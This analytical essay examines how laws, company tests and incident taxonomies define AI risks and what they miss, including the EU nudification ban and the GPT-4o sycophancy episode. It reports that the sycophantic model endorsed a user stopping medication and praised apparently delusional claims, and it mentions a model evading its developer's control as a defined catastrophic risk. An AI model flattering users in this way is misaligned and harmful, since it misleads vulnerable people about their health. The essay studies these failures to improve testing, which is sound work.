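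Legislators may have considered this a matter for criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing manipulated intimate images without consent. Prosecutors can then pursue the person who shares an image, but the directive doesn't stop a company from offering the tool.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act meant mainly to simplify the rules and delay some of them. The proposal did not include the ban, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* points out. The outrage over Grok followed around the turn of the year. France and Spain asked for a ban, but the Council's third draft did not mention one, and Stieffatre concluded in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* that the other governments had apparently not accepted the request.

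The setback was brief. Ireland had already supported a ban in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), while warning that careless drafting could have unintended effects. The Council included a ban in its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own version at about the same time. They reached a deal in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the deal directly to the Grok scandal. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

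The final wording avoids the weakness of the original Act by looking beyond a system's intended purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from selling systems intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits them from selling a system without reasonable safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A test based only on intended purpose would have covered dedicated nudification apps but not Grok, which xAI offered as a general assistant.

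For adults, the new category covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude images that show neither. Many of the Grok images that caused the outrage reportedly showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban may not cover some of the abuse that led to it. Legislators had reason to keep the ban narrow, because they had to justify it as a limit on freedom of expression. But someone could still humiliate a colleague with images that the ban doesn't cover.

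EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised how legislators made the new prohibitions. It also criticised the rest of the Omnibus, which postponed many of the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028. The same law that added the prohibitions therefore delayed protection against problems already on the list, such as unfair software for ranking job applicants.

### More than fifty deaths in a single incident

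California instead defined the harm partly by its size. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's paraphrase of the definition omits serious injuries.

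The words "single incident" can matter more than the number. In each of the following hypothetical cases, an AI agent acting without human oversight hacks into medical devices, and the only people injured are those who die.

| Hypothetical case | Deaths per incident | Total deaths | More than 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack on a hospital | 51 | 51 | Yes |
| 60 attacks on patients at home | 1 | 60 | No |
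| 1,000 attacks on hospitals | 50 | 50,000 | No |

More people die in the second case than in the first, but the test applies the limit of 50 to each incident separately, and each of the 60 incidents kills only one person. The third case is extremely unlikely, but it shows that the definition puts no upper limit on the total.

A lawyer could argue that one faulty update caused all 60 deaths at home and was itself the single incident. If a court agreed, the case would meet the test. The result would depend on how the court counted incidents, even though the deaths would be the same either way.

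A rule like this makes sense because a number is easier to apply than a word such as "catastrophic", and courts already deal with individual deaths through ordinary liability law. A developer that foresaw the 60 deaths might also realise that the same flaw could cause a much larger attack, which would qualify. But liability law works best when people notice that something has gone wrong. If the victims lived in 60 different towns, each local investigator would see one device failure, and only someone who put the cases together would suspect the model. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require developers to plan for that kind of pattern.

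The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts an incident as "serious" if it leads directly or indirectly to even one death, so the 60 deaths would be 60 serious incidents. The EU definition is for reporting harm after it happens, while California's is for planning ahead. California also requires developers to report some smaller events, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The problem is therefore mostly in planning, because a developer could learn about scattered deaths from its reports without having to treat them as a catastrophic risk.

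### Legal certainty and ways to amend the lists

Legislators usually defend definite categories by appealing to legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to work out in advance what the law requires of them. In the Slovenian draft, this is the reason for defining AI clearly, though the definition should also be flexible enough for future technology. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Omnibus, used the same argument for its new deadlines, saying in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the Omnibus "was about establishing legal certainty".

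There is a very strong argument that prohibitions should name the specific practices they ban. Breaking the nudification ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It would be unfair to impose such a fine for a practice that nobody had described beforehand, so a ban on "other harmful uses of AI" would be a bad law. A duty to look for other risks is different because a company can search and report the results without knowing in advance what it will find. An open category therefore suits the Code of Practice better than a list of crimes.

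The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act, a relatively quick procedure in which Parliament or the Council can block the addition but doesn't have to negotiate the text line by line. However, the new use must belong to one of the eight areas. Adding a new area or a new ban requires a full law, as the ban on nudification did.

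The full procedure can be fairly quick when governments agree. Legislators added the nudification ban within about eight months of the Commission's Omnibus proposal, partly because they were already amending the Act for other reasons. They might wait much longer for a suitable legislative proposal before addressing a less shocking harm.

California's law requires a narrower review, in which a state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but need not consider the definition of catastrophic risk. The figure of 50 and the words "single incident" could therefore remain even if AI began to cause many small disasters.

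Frequent changes to the law can also create problems. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a standard vocabulary for documenting AI risks while the Act was still under negotiation, and worked through seven versions of the text. They warn that delegated acts, though meant to keep the law up to date, leave companies uncertain about what they must document.

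The amendment that Clarke and colleagues proposed in 2021 would have added little to this uncertainty. Companies could still have consulted a published list, and the Commission would still have had to show that a new use was at least as dangerous as those already on it. But the Commission could have added a medical chatbot to the list even though the chatbot fit none of the eight areas.

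## Problems with no test, and ways to look for them

A company can add a risk to its tests much faster than legislators can add one to a law, but someone has to notice the problem first. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. Staff had discussed this danger, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway because it had no test for the problem and its existing tests gave good results.

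### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

A sycophantic language model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company accidentally made its GPT-4o model more sycophantic.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that do well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

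Three kinds of evidence mattered most in the decision to release the update.

| Check before release | Result | What it could show about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Very little, because none of them tracked it |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Possibly the reverse of the truth, because people often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | That something was wrong, but not what |

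The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up clicks, which were also one of the trial's measures. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well in the trial.

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it before release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style.

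OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem in early use, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those few days. In one, the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

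### The tests and lawsuits that followed

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by the time it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better, according to the company's system card. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post that quotes the system card, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. A test built from known examples might miss this subtler flattery.

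Tests for emotional reliance took longer. In its 2 May account, OpenAI said that it was researching the subject but had not yet made it part of the release process. It released another version of GPT-5 on 15 August, before publishing the first results on 27 October. It published them together with results from a new test for conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

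When OpenAI later ran the new tests on that August version, the model did badly on both, giving acceptable responses only 27% of the time on the mental health test. Its lowest score in the older categories was 65%. OpenAI had built the new tests around cases that its models handled badly, so low scores were to be expected and are weak evidence of how the model does in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI had released the August version without knowing either score.

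Both tests have been part of OpenAI's pre-release safety review since the *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, which covers GPT-5.1. The *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the first tests specifically for users under 18. These are improvements, but OpenAI is adding tests for one named problem at a time, and each test protects users only after it is added.

GPT-4o itself stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the model was still OpenAI's highest-scoring for sycophancy when the company withdrew it.

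By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits over GPT-4o. Seven, filed in November 2025, allege that the company released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites the Associated Press. Four of the seven users had died by suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. It expects them to join a group of California cases about ChatGPT. Later that month a couple alleged that ChatGPT had helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. No court has yet tested that claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*.

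The suits bear on more than the April update, which was live for only a few days. If the plaintiffs can prove that the internal warnings existed, that would mean OpenAI knew about sycophancy before GPT-4o's original release and still left it out of its risk assessment.

### Asking testers to look for anything

In ordinary red-teaming, a company asks testers to make the model fail in a particular way, such as by giving instructions for making a weapon. In open-ended red-teaming, it gives them the model and some time but doesn't tell them which harm to look for. They use the model as they like, save any exchange that troubles them and write down why. Someone then groups the notes, and any group that no existing test covers may need a new test.

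OpenAI's hands-on testers did something close to this in April 2025, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks" and uses to catch what automated tests miss. They noticed a problem that nobody had told them to look for, but they couldn't say what it was. A follow-up session might have helped. For instance, a tester could have shown the model a bad business plan twice, once as its proud author and once as a sceptical investor, and compared the replies.

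Open-ended testers can easily miss uncommon problems. If a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations, a team that holds 500 conversations has only about a 39% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Some of the most serious situations are rarer still. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Testers who used the model only for their own everyday needs would probably never send such a message. They could pretend to be a user in crisis, but only if someone realized that such users mattered. A company can improve its chances of finding such problems by recruiting testers who already know these users, such as psychiatric nurses.

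Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, finds rare and serious flaws that conventional tests miss. They also warn that it is expensive and may overlook whole classes of risk, as well as behaviour that emerges over time. A tester who works for a week, for example, can't find out whether six months of daily conversation would make a user emotionally dependent on the model.

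Engineers in other industries use a compromise between a free search and a checklist. In a hazard and operability study, which Ziosi and colleagues describe among other techniques, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system and ask what could go wrong. A team that applied "more" to a chatbot's agreement with its users would quickly arrive at sycophancy. The guidewords don't have to name the harm, but someone still has to think of agreement as a feature to vary.

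### Grouping real conversations

Instead of asking testers to imagine what users might do, a company can look at what users actually do. The difficulty is that nobody can read millions of private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to have its Claude models do most of the reading:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done.
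2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result on a map, which they can colour by features such as how often Claude refused a request.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it often.

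Clio found abuse that a check of single conversations would miss. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that the company's existing filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and that they wrongly flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a suspicious cluster turns out to matter.

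Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems when it first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. The election search was only partly open-ended, because a model first selected conversations related to American politics and voting. If someone had been manipulating voters through conversations that looked like dating advice, this step could have excluded those conversations.

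Clio can't identify very rare behaviour, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, partly because it ordinarily discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how private information might be extracted from such systems, gives the example of clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. With that minimum, a pattern that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000 and be discarded. In a sample of a million, it would appear about 100 times and could be kept if Clio put those conversations in the same cluster. Anthropic turns off the minimum size for safety investigations, but even then a single case of extreme misuse doesn't form a pattern.

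Clio also analyzes only conversations, so it can't detect whether a user followed bad advice or identify a purpose the user hides.

A less obvious limit is that the questions in the first step are fixed in advance, even though the clusters they produce are not. Anthropic's main survey grouped a million conversations by the task users wanted done. If a sycophantic model praised a terrible business plan, this survey would probably group the conversation under business advice, along with conversations in which the model gave honest criticism. To find sycophancy, an analyst would need to ask about the replies, for instance how often the model disagreed with the user.

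OpenAI now also studies real conversations, but it first defines a problem with the help of clinicians and then measures how common it is. It used this method to estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Unlike a set of clusters, this gives the company a figure it can track, but it works only for problems that someone has already defined.

### Building categories from incident reports

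Researchers can also start with harm that has already happened. They collect reports of incidents, describe what went wrong in each, group similar cases and name each group. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Another collection, AIAAIC, has more than 2,200 incidents, and the classification of harms developed from it has 69 subcategories, as Golpayegani and colleagues note.

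Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from these two collections. They started with a list of harms merged from earlier taxonomies and changed it where the incidents didn't fit. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement.

Only one of the 41 harms on their final list was missing from the earlier work they reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that their editors could not cope and closed online submissions. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term effects of AI on human creativity, but not the immediate burden on people who have to sort human work from AI-generated work.

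Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) relied less on existing lists in *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems, kept the 68 for which they could find a credible record of the conversation, and derived ten categories from them. Some categories are familiar, such as misinformation, which accounts for more than a third of the cases. Others describe failures that a list of dangerous topics would be unlikely to suggest, such as "interaction disconnect", which includes a chatbot saying goodbye while the customer still has questions.

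These categories reflect the viewpoint of the companies that run the chatbots, because Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately looked at harm to those companies. In almost 90% of cases, that harm was mainly damage to the company's reputation. A researcher who started with harm to users might have grouped the same 68 conversations differently.

Incident reports remain a poor source for slow harm such as psychological addiction, as Li and colleagues accept, because both of their collections define an incident as a single event. Companies also have little reason to publicise problems that they find during development. Even a perfect record would contain only what has already happened, and Le Jeune and colleagues accept for this reason that people still need lists based on theory. (Researchers can, however, use how often each kind of incident recurs to estimate how many kinds are missing.)

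The newer collections are meant to make incidents more useful for testing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers failures of AI agents and requires each entry to include a description of how the agent failed, which the general collections don't explicitly record. Developers can then turn real failures into test scenarios and check whether their automatically generated tests would have included them.

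### Do the experts' categories fit real incidents?

The evidence on this is mixed, and it differs between the names of harms and the tools meant to detect them.

Existing categories cover the harms fairly well. Li and colleagues needed to add only one harm. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, derived six categories of risk to children from guides by three expert organisations, and most of the 90 relevant incidents in the two collections fitted one of them.

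This is good evidence that experts have thought of the harms that reach the news, but weaker evidence that they have thought of everything. Kong points out that reported incidents tend to be extreme, and extreme cases are the easiest to foresee. Li and colleagues also began with the existing categories, which probably made it easier to see a new incident as an old harm.

Tools do much worse. Le Jeune and colleagues ran their 68 harmful conversations through ten moderation systems, along with corrected versions in which the chatbot behaved properly. They also gave three general-purpose language models their own ten categories and asked them to do the same job. Some of the results were:

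| System | Harmful conversations caught, of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with the new categories | 61 | 5 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the moderation systems, because several were designed to catch things like hate speech rather than made-up refund policies, and GPT-4o had the advantage of categories drawn from the same 68 conversations. But a company that installed one of these systems and assumed its chatbot was safe would have missed many of the failures that embarrassed other companies.

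Kong's second experiment supports the same conclusion. A language model wrote 65 harmful requests based on 13 real incidents in education, and three versions of Llama Guard, a widely available filter, flagged only 48 to 51% of them. More than half of the requests were about cheating. People can reasonably disagree about whether asking for help to cheat in a maths test is "unsafe". A filter built for violent crime and similar dangers would not be expected to flag it, though a school might care about it a great deal.

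The largest gap is in MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk. Popchanovska and colleagues compared it with the responses reported in news articles about AI incidents, which they extracted with a language model. They classified 6,893 of 9,705 entries and had to add four categories, including legal action and "avoidance and denial". The subcategories they added account for 37 to 42% of all labels, depending on the collection. The taxonomy lists ways to make AI safer, so it understandably leaves out denial, but a planner who used it to predict how companies behave after an accident would miss some of the most common reactions.

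On this evidence, harms more often have a name but no working test than no name at all. Before April 2025, for example, OpenAI had a word for sycophancy, a rule against it and internal discussions about it, but no working test. If that is typical, a company may learn more by checking which of its existing rules it never tests than by trying to imagine new dangers. It would still need an open search for problems like the flood of stories that overwhelmed the magazines.

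### Comparing one open search with another

The main objection to open searches is that they are hard to repeat. OpenAI could run its October 2025 tests on the August model and get directly comparable scores. It could not repeat a tester's first impression, because the tester has since read about the problem. If one team finds three problems in one model and another team finds seven in a second model, the second model may be worse, or the second team may have been more observant.

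Studies of incidents have this difficulty too. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subjects of fake images. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents and found that the vast majority harmed the user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. But the method may also account for part of the difference, because the earlier team had language models classify the incidents, while Li's team did it by hand.

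Someone still has to name whatever an open search finds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and may not even agree on when one incident ends and another begins. Li and colleagues could have put the flooded magazines under "pollution of information ecosystem", which was already on their list, but they created a new category because they thought the burden on editors was a separate harm. I doubt every team would have made the same choice.

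Clio still depends on this judgement, but a model makes it by naming the clusters. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy. The researchers had chosen those categories before generating the conversations, so the result shows that Clio can recover a structure that is already known, which is easier than finding a problem that has no name yet.

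These objections are good reasons not to use an open search to rank models or to decide whether one has improved since last year, but they are not good reasons to stop searching. A company can use an open search to find a problem and then build a fixed test to track it, as OpenAI eventually did with sycophancy. It can make the search easier to judge by publishing the instructions, the number of hours and the kinds of people involved, and by having two people name the groups separately before comparing their answers.

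It is harder to decide what to do in the days between the first suspicion of a problem and the first test for it. OpenAI has promised to block a launch on the basis of qualitative signals, even when its measurements look good. If it took this literally, almost any complaint about tone could stop an update. A more practical rule would be to delay the release briefly when several testers report the same unease and no existing test covers it, so that someone can find out what is bothering them. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week would have done OpenAI very little harm. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the company now works this way. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

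## How missing categories distort risk estimates, and how to estimate what is missing

Even an open-ended search for problems produces a list, and whoever uses that list has to judge how much danger lies outside it. Psychologists have found that people give too little weight to what a list omits, even when it has an "other" category and the instructions warn that it is incomplete. Statistical methods can estimate what is missing without relying on anyone's impression, though AI data violate several of their assumptions.

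### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. The study was later reprinted as *Fault Trees* (2012), and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its instructions and results.

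The researchers showed college students a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of 100 delays from starting failures were caused by each branch, with their answers adding up to 100. Two more groups saw pruned trees with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

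If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the whole share of those branches to "other".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
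| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent figure for "other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

With the first pruned tree, the share of failures that students assigned to "other" should have risen sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it didn't quite double. Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that students could still see. They attributed 43% of failures to the battery instead of 26%, although they had no new information about batteries.

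A second experiment gave the same result. More worryingly, people who saw a pruned tree also judged the overall chance of a car failing to start to be lower.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did little better. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree assigned 21.5% to "other", while the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That may be slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

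The groups' answers were inconsistent, but nobody checked them against real breakdowns, so it is unclear which group was right. For example, the students with the full tree could have overestimated ignition problems.

The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. The number of headings an assessor gives a risk can therefore affect how large it looks. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) similarly warns that an oversimplified taxonomy can mislead people about how severe harms are. If a taxonomy had three headings for cyberattacks and one for manipulation, its users might well worry more about cyberattacks before seeing any evidence.

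### Why "other" gets too little

The researchers attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. People think of specific faults when they see "ignition system" but not when they see "all other problems."

Two other explanations are possible. People may trust whoever drew the tree and reasonably assume that any missing causes are minor. They may also assign a missing cause to a branch that is still there. A loose wire, for instance, could belong to the battery or the ignition.

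Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. Availability had a broad effect, and ambiguous categories added to it. Credibility explained none of the bias, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. So people did not give "other" low figures because they sensibly trusted an expert's diagram.

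Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem with AI than with cars, because the categories are less settled. If assessors put the lending error shared by many banks under "reliability", reliability will look like a larger problem, and "other" will contain no sign that a category is missing.

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo had already found the same bias among professional managers in 1988. They also tried a remedy based on the availability explanation, getting people to think of more causes before giving any numbers.

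Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Describing something in more detail usually increases its support. Suppose the named branches in a tree of car problems have a total support of 6 and "all other problems" has 1. The share for "other" is 1/7, or about 14%. If someone lists what "other" contains and its support rises to 5, its share becomes 5/11, or about 45%, though nothing about the cars has changed.

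In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others gave separate figures for cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Professionals also give higher estimates when a category is split up. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff of large accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when the researchers split it into four equivalent parts.

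Using an AI model to make the estimates may not avoid the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two models on questions where exactly one of three labels applied. Both models gave a lower probability that either of two labels applied than the sum of the probabilities they gave those labels separately. The gap was 14 percentage points for one model and 4 for the other.

Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies. Assessors could therefore ask how many of the next 100 incidents will come from unlisted risks, instead of asking for a probability. This might help a little, but the car experiment also used a frequency question.

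*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival explanation that matters for the remedy. In its model, random noise in people's memory is enough to produce the pattern. People recall examples and misread each one with a small probability d, so an event with a true probability p gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)p + d. If d is 5%, an impossible event gets an estimate of 5% and a 10% risk gets 14%. Four separate risks of 2.5%, which add up to the same 10%, get about 7% each and 29% in total.

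If this is right, adding headings will raise the total risk estimate whether or not the new risks are serious, so a longer list can overstate the danger just as a short one can understate it. Assessors should therefore look for missing causes before they estimate, but they shouldn't assume that the resulting higher number is correct.

### The test nobody has run on AI risks

Nobody seems to have repeated the pruned-tree experiment with AI risks. The nearest study is probably *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). Its 960 participants in the United States received scenarios about a fictional chatbot and were asked to name possible failures or shown some. They widely recognised failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin with developers' choices, such as how a company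 collects its data.

The availability heuristic would predict this, but the researchers didn't test how removing categories from a list changes the probabilities people assign to the rest. They also left out one known failure, AI's demand for resources, because it usually doesn't show up in a single conversation.

*RiskLens* (2026) is closer to the 1988 remedy. Its participants assessed an AI system, looked at real incidents involving AI, and revised their assessments. They said they had considered a broader range of risk categories, and at least one revised assessment contained concerns missing from the first. This evidence is mostly self-reported and doesn't show whether the estimates became more accurate.

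Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively. They could give one group of AI safety staff the seven domains of the MIT repository and an "other" category, and give a second group only four of the domains and "other". Each group would estimate how 100 future serious incidents would divide among its categories. If AI experts performed like the mechanics, only about 40% of the share that the first group gave to the three missing domains would move to "other" in the second group. The result would be useful because most AI companies monitor only a few areas of risk.

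### Why a total over listed risks is too low

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk assessment as a list of scenarios, each with a probability p and a consequence x. The expected harm from N scenarios is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

A risk assessment can list only a finite number of scenarios, but there is no limit to the ways things can go wrong. Critics had raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of accident risks at American nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick answer it by adding one more scenario that covers everything not on the list. Its probability is the catch-all probability.

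Each term is a probability multiplied by an amount of harm, so none can be negative. If the estimates for the listed scenarios are right, their sum is a lower bound on the total risk, because leaving out the last term can't make it too high.

For example, an assessor might list five mutually exclusive ways a model could cause a catastrophe this year and give each a 1% chance, for a total of 5%. If the list contains 80% of the true probability, the real figure is 6.25%, and if it contains half, 10%. A company with a 6% limit would approve the model at 5% but reject it at 6.25% or 10%. Reporting 5% as the total risk amounts to setting the catch-all probability, which covers everything not on the list, at zero, and very few assessors would defend that.

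The lower bound depends on accurate estimates. In the car experiment, students who saw a pruned tree assigned too much probability to the battery, and an assessor could likewise overestimate a listed AI risk. That error might partly offset the omission of other risks, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel exactly.

Choosing the catch-all probability is hard. The fact that no unlisted catastrophe has happened yet is some evidence, but it is weak for a young technology. If such catastrophes had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 5% chance of going ten years without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For 1,000 years without one, the annual chance that gives the same 5% is only 0.3%. Nuclear engineers can reach 1,000 years by adding together the operating years of many similar reactors. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the absence of catastrophes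 with old models is less evidence about the next one.

Experts can also give a range for the catch-all probability, but it will probably be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the actual height, but none of the seven ranges included it.

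The severity of the catch-all scenario is also uncertain. Unlisted harms may be milder on average, because assessors tend to start with the worst harms they can think of. But the lack of specific safeguards against unlisted harms could make them more damaging.

Nuclear risk analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what a model leaves out. They distinguish it from uncertainty about a number in the model, such as how often a pump fails, and from uncertainty about whether the model represents the plant correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance divides it into known omissions, such as a type of accident outside the study's scope, and contributors to risk that nobody has thought of. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from a known omission. For unknown ones, engineers rely on safety margins and several independent layers of protection, since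 a thick containment building can help in an accident nobody anticipated.

The problem also affects long-term forecasts for nuclear waste. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) report that Finland's nuclear regulator, commenting on the planned repository at Olkiluoto, said current ways of building scenarios may partly lack "comprehensiveness". They may not cover all the ways different factors could significantly affect the site.

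A catch-all cannot yet correct most AI assessments. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for the risks in its models, so there was no published total to which a catch-all could be added. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people usually convey deep uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks through discussion or several scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a more quantitative approach that searches more broadly for hazards and requires assessors to document the reasons behind expert judgements. A broader search would raise the lower bound, but the total would still need a term for whatever the search missed.

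### Making room for a new risk

When an assessor discovers a risk that wasn't on the list, the probabilities of the listed risks have to change too. The assessor can't calculate the change with ordinary Bayesian updating, because it only moves probability among possibilities already considered, and the new risk had no probability to update.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

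new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

Suppose a team thinks a chatbot's next serious incident has a 50% chance of being caused by wrong advice, 30% by leaked data and 20% by hacking. The team then learns about sycophancy and gives it a 10% chance. Under the rule, the other three fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, which keeps them in the ratio 5:3:2.

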